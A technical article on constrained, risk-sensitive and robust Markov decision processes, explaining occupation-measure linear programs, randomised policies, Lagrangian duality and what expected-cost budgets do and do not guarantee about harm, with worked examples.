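# Constrained, risk-sensitive and robust Markov decision processes and the bounds they place on unsafe behaviour

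## Markov decision processes and what it means to bound harm

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully predict. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The model comes from operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error.

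The only objective in an ordinary MDP is to collect as much reward as possible on average. Constrained, risk-sensitive and robust MDPs extend this model to cases where some courses of action cause harm and the designer wants a mathematical limit on that harm. The limit may apply to the average amount of harm, its probability or the severity of the worst cases, and the designer may want it to hold even if the model is somewhat wrong.

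### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$ and a probability distribution over starting states. In a navigation example, the state is the agent's location and the actions are steps north, south, east or west. For a conversational agent, the state is the transcript so far, the action is the next statement, and the reward may be 1 if the agent books the trip the customer wanted and 0 otherwise.

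The next state must depend only on the present one, and the person who writes the model is partly responsible for ensuring this. The state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. If a vehicle's brakes wear with use, for example, the state has to record brake wear as well as position and speed.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general policies are history-dependent and randomised, meaning that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution that can depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A stationary deterministic policy is a table with one action for each state.

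The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi,\ s_0=s\right].$$

Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step, because the expected undiscounted total up to the stopping time then equals the discounted value. A discount factor of 0.99 thus corresponds to a run of 100 steps on average.

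In a finite-horizon MDP, each run has a fixed length $H$ instead. The return is the sum of the rewards over those $H$ steps, usually without a discount, and the transition probabilities and reward function may change from one step to the next.

### Why one fixed action per state is enough

Write $V^*(s)$ for the best value that any policy can reach from $s$, history-dependent and randomised policies included. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

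$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In words, the best total from a state is the largest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted best total from the next state. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is stationary, deterministic and optimal from every starting state.

This result means that the agent gains nothing from memory or randomisation. The proof in Agarwal and colleagues' book starts after the first step, with the agent in some state $s'$. A policy's actions from then on may depend on how the agent reached $s'$, but some other policy would act the same way if it started in $s'$, and by the Markov property the probabilities of what follows would be the same. The best value the agent can still achieve is therefore $V^*(s')$ however it reached $s'$, so it can ignore the history.

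Randomising among actions cannot do better than the best of them, because it earns an average of what those actions earn, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Finally, with an infinite horizon and a constant discount, the problem from a given state is the same at step 500 as at step 0, so an action that is best in a state at one step is best there at every step. Applying the inequality $V^*(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma V^*(s_1)]$ again at $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on completes the proof, because the remaining term shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time and tends to zero.

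The last argument fails when the horizon is finite, because an investment that pays off after three steps is worthless with one step left. Solving backwards from the final step gives an optimal policy that is still deterministic but depends on the time as well as the state. Including the time in the state makes the policy stationary again but requires a larger table.

The theorem assumes that the objective is a single expected sum, which splits into an immediate term and a future term, and that no constraint links the agent's choices in different states. It also assumes that the agent observes the true state and that the model's transition probabilities are correct. Each safety criterion violates at least one of these assumptions, so the agent may need randomisation or memory.

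### How hard the problem is

With four actions and twenty states there are more than a trillion stationary deterministic policies, so practical methods don't check them one by one. Value iteration starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound in Agarwal and colleagues' book guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the optimal value after about 1,450 rounds. Policy iteration instead computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, switches each state to the action that is best under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

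Comparing the difficulty of the safety criteria takes a few terms from complexity theory:

- An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, which for an MDP means the number of states and actions and the bits needed to write down the probabilities, rewards and discount factor.
- It is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic operations depends in this way on the number of states and actions alone, however many digits the numbers have.
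- It runs in *pseudo-polynomial time* if the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the numbers in the input, though not necessarily in the count of their digits.
- A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time; nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and few researchers expect one.
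- *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest members (the PSPACE-complete problems) are at least as hard as anything in NP.
- A *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme* (FPTAS) is an algorithm that comes within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input length and $1/\varepsilon$.

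The difference between a number's size and its number of digits matters even for an ordinary MDP, because of the discount factor. A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999999$ takes only a few digits to write, but it makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ a million. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) built a three-state MDP on which value iteration is slow for this reason. The agent can incur a single cost of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ now, or enter a state that costs 1 at every later step, for a total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99 the totals are 98.01 and 99, so the single cost is better. But value iteration from zero includes only one more future step per round, so it ranks the recurring cost as better for about 458 rounds.

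Linear programming nevertheless solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time. Littman and colleagues knew of no strongly polynomial algorithm, but Ye (2011) later proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* that policy iteration is one when the discount factor is fixed. The guarantee fails without discounting. Ye reports that policy iteration can take exponentially many steps on MDPs judged by their average cost per step.

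Small changes to the model can make the problem intractable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees the state only partially, and NP-complete if it sees nothing. Even when the running time is polynomial, it is polynomial in the number of states, which can be very large. A world described by thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and the number of possible transcripts for a conversational agent is far larger.

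### A separate signal for harm

The framework described so far does not distinguish harm from a missed opportunity, since both lower the reward. Some researchers think this is right. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues aim to state the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than to confirm or refute it.

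Safety formulations instead keep the reward and add a second function, the cost $c(s,a)$, which records the harm done at each step, and a budget $d$ that limits that harm. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, defends this practice as convenient, because the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives, one to optimise and the others to restrict policies. A hospital, for instance, may know how many adverse events per thousand patients it will tolerate but not how many units of reward one such event is worth.

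*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason as well. It shows that, for a broad family of problems that includes constrained MDPs, no fixed reward function of state and action can express the goals in general. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of harm gives an ordinary MDP again, but the resulting policy may not keep to the harm budget.

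If the cost signal, which measures harm, has the same discount factor of 0.99 as reward, an injury at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of the same injury at step 0. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) therefore gives cost a separate discount factor. No theorem about cost covers harms that the cost function leaves out.

The total cost of one run, $C$, is a random variable because the world is random, and perhaps the policy too. Bounding harm means limiting some feature of the distribution of $C$, and designers can reasonably choose different features.

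A designer can limit the average harm by requiring $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, which is the constraint in a constrained MDP. This limit still allows a disaster if it is rare enough.

A chance constraint caps a probability, such as that of any harm, $\Pr(C > 0)$, or of harm beyond the budget, $\Pr(C > d)$. Almost-sure constraints are the strict case, in which the probability of exceeding the budget must be zero.

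Conditional Value-at-Risk and entropic risk both reflect how bad the worst runs are. Conditional Value-at-Risk averages $C$ over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and entropic risk gives large totals exponentially more weight.

All the quantities above are calculated from a model, and Pérez (2026) points out in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that in practice its transition probabilities may be inaccurate or come from a limited number of samples. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of plausible ones and evaluates each policy under the worst of them. This approach can be combined with the earlier measures, for example to calculate the worst-case average harm or the worst-case probability of harm.

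### Two routes

The choice of question can change the answer. For example, an agent chooses once between two routes. Route A gives a reward of 10 and causes harm of size 1 with probability 0.10. Route B gives a reward of 6 and causes harm of size 20 with probability 0.01.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 6 |
| Size of the harm, if it happens | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of harm | 0.10 | 0.01 |
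| Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Route A is safer when measured by expected harm, at 0.1 against 0.2 for route B, but B is safer when measured by probability of harm, at 0.01 against 0.10. Over a thousand trips, route A leads on average to 100 small harms, with a total harm of 100, and route B to 10 large ones, with a total of 200.

Both rankings are valid. The expected harm counts one harm of size 20 as equal to twenty harms of size 1, while the probability of harm ignores size. Using the expectation seems right to most people when the harms are scratched bumpers, whose repair bills add up, but using the probability is easier to defend when any harm means a halt to operations and an inquiry.

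## Limiting expected harm with a linear program

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own budget. The agent seeks the highest expected reward among the policies whose expected total cost stays within every budget. With one cost function $c$, a budget $d$ and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

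The budget links the agent's choices in different states, because using more of it in one state leaves less for the others. Using the Bellman equation to choose the best action separately in each state therefore no longer works. Linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, works because it can treat all the states at once.

### The two routes with a limit on risk

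Suppose the designer of the route-choosing agent limits the probability of harm to 0.05. Let the cost be 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a route is then its probability of harm, 0.10 for route A and 0.01 for route B. If the agent takes route A with probability $x$, the problem is to maximise $10x + 6(1-x)$ subject to

$$0.10\,x + 0.01\,(1-x) \le 0.05.$$

The constraint simplifies to $x \le 4/9$. Since the reward rises with $x$, the agent should take route A with probability 4/9 and route B with probability 5/9, for an expected reward of 7.78. An agent that cannot randomise must take route B every time and earns only 6.

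The limit of 0.05 holds before the agent draws its route. On the four trips in nine when it draws route A, the risk rises to 0.10, twice the limit. If the cost function instead measured the size of the harm and the budget were at least 0.1, the agent would take route A on every trip.

### Counting visits

With many steps, expected reward is no longer a linear function of the action probabilities, because an early action changes which states the agent reaches later. It is linear in a different set of unknowns, the occupation measure

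$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

which is the expected discounted number of times the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Multiplying each count by the reward for that visit and adding up gives the expected total reward, $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Expected cost works the same way.

The counts have to be consistent with the transition probabilities. The agent can be in state $s$ because it started there, which contributes $\mu(s)$, or because it moved there from some state $s'$ after an action $a'$. The arrival comes one step after the visit to $s'$, so it counts $\gamma$ times as much. This gives one flow equation for each state, and the linear program is

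$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \rho(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

Each further cost adds one more inequality like the last. The solution yields a policy by division: in state $s$ the agent takes action $a$ with probability

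$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

Where the denominator is zero the agent never visits the state, and any action will do.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this policy produces the counts $\rho$. Let $x(s)$ be the total count for state $s$. If the agent follows $\pi$, the flow equations have one equation and one unknown $x(s)$ per state, and because $\gamma<1$ they have exactly one solution. The true visit counts of $\pi$ and the totals from the linear program both solve these equations, so they are equal.

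The same argument shows that the agent needs no memory. Any policy, even one that uses the past, has an occupation measure that satisfies the flow equations. Dividing each state-action count by the total for its state gives a stationary randomised policy with the same occupation measure, and hence the same expected reward and cost. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends this result to discounted problems with countably many states, where the linear program has infinitely many variables.

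Suppose, for example, that a factory runs fast or slow at each step. Running fast earns 2 and emits one unit of pollution, while running slow earns 1 and emits none. The discount factor is 0.99 and the budget is 10 units of discounted pollution. The problem has only one state, so the flow equation for the total count is $x = 1 + 0.99x$, which gives $x = 100$. The best solution has a count of 10 for fast and 90 for slow, so the factory runs fast with probability 0.1 at each step. The total discounted reward is 110.

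Optimal policies generally use up the whole budget, as in both examples. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every policy that maximises reward without the constraint exceeds the budget, then every optimal policy of the CMDP has an expected cost of exactly $d$. If an optimal policy had budget left, mixing a small share of the unconstrained optimum's occupation measure into its own would give another valid occupation measure, still within budget but with a higher reward, which is a contradiction. An optimal policy therefore has no safety margin beyond the one the designer builds into $d$. If the model underestimates the policy's cost even slightly, the policy will exceed the budget in the real world.

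### Why the problem is tractable

The linear program has one variable for each pair of state and action. It has one constraint per state and one per budget, plus the requirement that counts be non-negative. Algorithms from around 1980 solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and bits in the coefficients, so a CMDP, like an ordinary MDP, can be solved in polynomial time. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of lecture notes, gives the ease of adding constraints as an advantage of solving MDPs this way.

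Littman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the polynomial-time algorithms then available ran extremely slowly in practice. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment, because the special structure of these linear programs allows methods that exploit sparsity and sampling.

The designer may also want to know whether any policy meets the budget. With a single cost, the designer can solve an ordinary MDP for the policy with the lowest expected cost and compare that cost with $d$. With several costs, the designer has to check whether a set of linear constraints has a solution, and Szepesvári notes that polynomial-time methods for doing this assume a well-conditioned problem.

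All of this relies on rewards and costs sharing a discount factor. A policy has a different occupation measure for each discount factor, so one set of flow equations cannot cover several. Szepesvári cites a theorem, proved by Feinberg in 2000, that deciding whether any policy is feasible is NP-hard with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints, each with its own discount factor. Deciding feasibility is also NP-hard if the agent is not allowed to randomise.

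### How much randomisation an optimal policy needs

With $K$ budgets, an optimal policy may have to randomise, but it needs to do so in at most $K$ states. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints. This program has $|S|+K$ constraints. Every state the agent visits must have at least one action with a positive count, which leaves at most $K$ extra actions to share among the states. With no budgets, the policy is therefore deterministic. With one budget, the agent randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

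Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved this bound for agents judged by their average reward and average costs per step over an endless run. He assumed finitely many states and actions and a *unichain* model, in which every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Under these assumptions, some optimal policy is stationary and randomises in at most $K$ states. For a single constraint, Ross also found an optimal round-robin policy that changes its action over time instead of randomising. For example, a factory limited to 0.1 units of pollution per step can run fast on every tenth step.

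*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) covers discounted problems with countably many states and compact action sets, under continuity conditions. If a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy is stationary and uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic stationary policy. This policy may have to randomise at infinitely many steps of a single run, so the paper also proves that another optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step, randomisation adds at most $K$ actions, and changes in the policy over time add at most $K$ more.

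A third option is to choose a deterministic stationary policy at random before the run begins and follow it throughout. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, studied undiscounted problems with non-negative costs in which the process can end in a cost-free state. They showed that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies is optimal. Earlier work had established the corresponding result for discounted MDPs.

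The factory can use any of the three kinds of policy, and each gives an expected reward of 110 and an expected discounted pollution of 10. The distributions of pollution are very different:

| Policy | Total discounted pollution in one run |
|---|---|
| At every step, run fast with probability 0.1 | Varies around 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 |
| Run fast for ten steps, run fast at the eleventh with probability 0.48, then always slow | 9.6 or 10.5 |
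| Before the run, choose "always fast" with probability 0.1, otherwise "always slow" | 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 |

These policies have the same occupation measure, so they correspond to the same solution of the linear program. A designer who considers one total of 100 worse than ten totals of 10 has to use something other than the program to choose among them, or adopt a different safety criterion.

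### Long-run averages without a linear program

For long-run averages, $\rho(s,a)$ becomes the fraction of time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and the flow equations require the flow into each state to equal the flow out. In a unichain model, solutions of these equations correspond exactly to stationary policies. This correspondence fails in a *weakly communicating* model, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

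For example, suppose a robot works at two sites, and at each step it can stay where it is or travel to the other site. Spending half its time staying at each site, and none travelling, satisfies the flow equations because nothing flows in or out. No stationary policy achieves this, because if the robot always stays, it never reaches the other site, and if it keeps moving between the sites, it spends some of its time travelling. A stationary policy can get arbitrarily close by making the robot travel very rarely, but dividing the counts, as in the discounted case, gives the useless policy of always staying.

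The set of occupation measures that stationary policies can achieve therefore has gaps and may not be convex, so optimising over it is not a linear program. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) proved in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, the set is missing only some boundary points of the full region and contains all of its interior and corners. So the best value that stationary policies can reach or approach equals the optimum of the linear program over the full region.

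From this they derived *strong duality*: if some stationary policy is feasible, there is a Lagrange multiplier λ for which the maximum of reward − λ(cost − budget) over policies equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. Many learning algorithms rely on this property, and previous proofs had assumed a unichain model or something stronger. The result does not require a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, although Yu and colleagues use that extra assumption to bound λ.

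A policy with memory can also close the gap. The robot can choose a site by coin toss at the start, go there and stay, which gives the right fractions on average over runs. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) uses the same construction for a remote-estimation problem in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent randomly selects a group of states at the first step, steers into that group and follows a deterministic policy from then on.

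Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality extends to *multichain* models, in which a policy may have several separate sets of states that it never leaves after entering.

### Why the best policy depends on the start

Unlike an ordinary MDP, a CMDP generally has no policy that is optimal from every starting state, because its budget limits the average cost over all possible runs. The cost of runs that start in one state therefore affects how much cost is allowed in runs that start in another.

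Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and a discount factor of zero, so only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right receives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The expected cost must not exceed zero. If half of all runs start on the left, the negative costs from the other half offset the cost of every move, so the agent should always move right. If three quarters start on the left, it should stay there with probability 2/3, and if all of them do, it should always stay.

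The designer therefore has to know the starting distribution or solve the problem again when it changes. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) develops bounds that avoid some of this work. The starting distribution appears only in the objective of the dual, the companion program that every linear program has. A dual solution for one distribution therefore satisfies the dual constraints for any other, and gives an upper bound on the best reward there. This bound was the tightest of the three compared numerically in the paper. It measures how much reward the old policy may be missing, but a separate calculation is needed to check whether that policy still meets the budget.

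The same dependence appears within a run. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy stays optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv (1996) constructed a multichain CMDP in *On constrained Markov decision processes* whose only optimal policy violates the principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average over runs. From the start, it has an even chance of entering a region where it gets no reward and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ and chooses between two regions. One gives a reward of 10 per step and keeps the average within the limit. The other gives a reward of 20 per step, but the agent spends 10 per cent of its time there in bad states.

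Choosing the region with a reward of 20 brings the overall average to 15 per cent, which is above the limit, so the optimal policy has to choose the region with a reward of 10. An agent that started at $y$ could choose the region with a reward of 20, since 10 per cent is below the limit. The agent that reaches $y$ from the start state therefore gives up reward because of a harm that could have happened earlier but did not.

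Haviv regarded this as a fault in the form of the constraint. Chong and colleagues answer that a version of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes as the process runs. The unlucky branch uses up part of the allowance, which leaves a limit of 5 per cent at $y$, and the policy is optimal under that limit. They concede that the adjustment can produce strange results in the other direction.

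In one example, a person wants to be broke no more than 30 per cent of the time on average, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money, because winning is so rare that whatever follows hardly affects the average. This is a serious weakness for safety, since a limit on expected cost constrains the agent least in unlikely situations, and many emergencies are unlikely. Haviv proposed imposing the limit on every run separately, but in his own example no policy could then satisfy it.

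### What a limit on the average implies about probability

A limit on expected cost does give some protection against large harms. If the total cost $C$ of a run is never negative and $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, then for every threshold $k>0$

$$\Pr(C \ge k) \le \frac{d}{k}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. Runs with a cost of at least $k$ contribute at least $k\Pr(C\ge k)$ to the average, and the other runs cannot lower it because their costs are not negative. The inequality holds for any distribution of non-negative costs $C$.

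When cost measures the size of the harm, route B has an expected cost of 0.2. For $k=20$ the inequality gives a probability of at most $0.2/20 = 0.01$, which equals the probability of harm on that route, so no general bound based on the expectation alone can be tighter.

The budget does not limit how severe the worst case can be. A harm of size 20,000 with probability 0.00001 has the same expected cost as route B, so it satisfies the same budget. The budget also does not limit the probability that a single run costs more than $d$. At $k=d$ the bound equals 1, and a policy that costs $1.01d$ on 99 per cent of runs and nothing on the rest has an expected cost of $0.9999d$, which is within the budget.

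A designer who wants the total cost to exceed $d$ with probability at most $\delta$ can lower the budget on expected cost from $d$ to $\delta d$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the new budget is $d/100$, which excludes a policy that costs exactly $d/2$ on every run, even though that policy never exceeds $d$.

A different cost function avoids this loss when the designer cares only about whether harm occurs. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first becomes unsafe and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of ever becoming unsafe. With discounting, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that the expected cost is the probability of becoming unsafe before the process stops, if the process continues after each step with probability $\gamma$. Late harms therefore add little to the expected cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, an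 agent certain to become unsafe at step 500 still satisfies a limit of 0.01.

Many safety problems instead assign a cost to every step the agent spends in an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case over a fixed number of steps. Without discounting, if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, Markov's inequality with $k=1$ gives a probability of at most $\delta$ that the agent is ever unsafe. Discounting weakens this guarantee by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and a slightly lower limit on expected cost restores it. The converse does not hold. An agent that enters an unsafe state with probability $\delta$ and then stays there for ten steps has an expected count of $10\delta$, so the limit on expected cost rules it out even though its probability of harm is within the limit.

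## Putting a price on harm

The linear program requires the transition probabilities, which an agent learning by trial and error does not know. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes the program as computationally challenging even for small state and action spaces. A common alternative replaces the budget constraint with a price per unit of cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and searches for a price at which the agent stays within the budget.

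### From a budget to a price

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian of a CMDP with budget $d$ is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The objective $L$ deducts $\lambda$ from the agent's return for each unit of cost above the budget $d$ and adds $\lambda$ for each unit below it. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. The maximum, $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, is the dual function.

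A feasible policy never incurs a net penalty, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Every nonnegative multiplier $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound $g(\lambda)$ on $P^*$, the optimal value of the CMDP. The difference between the lowest of these bounds and $P^*$ is the duality gap, which is zero under strong duality.

For the agent that takes route A with probability $x$ and may cause harm with probability at most 0.05, the Lagrangian is

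$$L(x,\lambda) = 6 + 0.04\lambda + (4 - 0.09\lambda)\,x.$$

Route A earns 4 more than route B and adds 0.09 to the probability of harm, so the agent is indifferent between them at a price of $4/0.09$, or about 44.4. It always takes A below that price, where $g(\lambda) = 10 - 0.05\lambda$, and always takes B above it, where $g(\lambda) = 6 + 0.04\lambda$. The two lines meet at a value of 7.78, which is also the optimal value of the linear program, so the duality gap is zero.

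### Why the gap is zero

Strong duality usually requires a convex problem, and a CMDP is not convex in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent has to turn left at two junctions in a row to reach a goal worth 1. Always turning left earns 1 and always turning right earns 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that turns left with probability 0.5 at each junction and earns only 0.25, less than their average return of 0.5. Averaging their occupation measures instead gives a policy that turns left with probability 0.5 at the first junction and always turns left at the second, which earns 0.5.

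In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used this property to prove strong duality for continuous states and actions. Let $p(b)$ be the best reward available with a budget of $b$. An equal mix of the occupation measures of the best policies for two budgets has the average of their rewards and the average of their costs, so $p$ at the average budget is at least the average of $p$ at the two budgets. The graph of $p$ is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch it at $b=d$ without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the optimal price. In the two-route problem, $p$ rises from 6 at a limit of 0.01 to 10 at a limit of 0.10, with a slope of 44.4. Raising the limit by one percentage point is worth about 0.44 units of reward.

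The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies the constraints with slack (the Slater condition). Without slack, the touching line may be vertical. For example, suppose the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, for a reward of $a$ and a cost of $a^2$. With a budget of zero it must pick 0, but at any finite price, the reward for some small positive $a$ exceeds the penalty. A finite CMDP does not have this problem, because linear programming duality gives a finite optimal price whenever a feasible policy exists. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already shown that the gap is zero for countable state spaces under suitable conditions.

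The Slater condition also limits how high the price can be. If a policy stays below the budget by a margin $\varphi$, its Lagrangian at the optimal price $\lambda^*$ is at least $J_r(\pi) + \lambda^*\varphi$ and at most $P^*$. So $\lambda^* \le (P^* - J_r(\pi))/\varphi$, and a smaller margin allows a higher price. Route B has a margin of 0.04, which gives a bound of exactly 44.4. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), which scales occupation measures to sum to 1, bounds the sum of the multipliers by $2/\varphi$.

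Neural networks and other parametrised policies cannot represent every possible policy, so Paternain and colleagues proved an approximate result for them. Suppose the parametrised family can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ in every state. The lowest dual value for the family then falls short of $P^*$ by at most

$$\big(B_0 + \|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1 B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

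where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the size of the reward and of the costs at each step, and $\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal prices for a slightly tighter problem. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because small errors in the action probabilities accumulate over a run. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\gamma=0.99$, both bounds equal to 1 and a price of 10, the shortfall is at most 1.1, in a problem where the total reward can reach 100.

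Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks in the literature fail this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. All these results also assume a single correct model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows by example that the duality gap can be positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

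### Finding the price

The dual function is the maximum of a collection of straight lines in $\lambda$, so it is convex, and it has only one unknown per budget however many states there are. Its slope at a given price is $d - J_c(\pi)$, the unused budget of the policy that is optimal at that price. Moving downhill on this function gives the following algorithm:

1. Start with some price, often zero.
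2. Solve the MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. Measure the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ of the resulting policy.
4. Change the price to $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and return to step 2.

The price rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays under it. Solving step 2 fully in every round takes a lot of computation, so primal-dual methods usually make a small improvement to the current policy instead.

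Paternain and colleagues proved that the full version brings the dual value close to $P^*$, if a reinforcement learning algorithm can solve each penalised problem to within a fixed error. They tested it on an agent that had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and could use the shorter but unsafe one with a probability of at most 1 per cent. The gap between the dual value and $P^*$ effectively vanished when they solved each penalised problem exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step per round. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. When they made the policy treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

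The convergence theorem concerns the number $g(\lambda)$. It does not guarantee that the policy at the final price is feasible.

### Why the policy keeps switching

With a step size of 100, each round in which the agent takes route A raises the price by 5, and each round with route B lowers it by 4. Starting from zero, the agent takes A nine times, until the price reaches 45. It then repeats this cycle of nine rounds forever:

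| Price | 45 | 41 | 46 | 42 | 47 | 43 | 48 | 44 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |

A smaller step size narrows the swings in the price, but the agent still switches between always taking A, which carries twice the permitted risk, and always taking B. A designer who stops the algorithm is left with one of these two policies.

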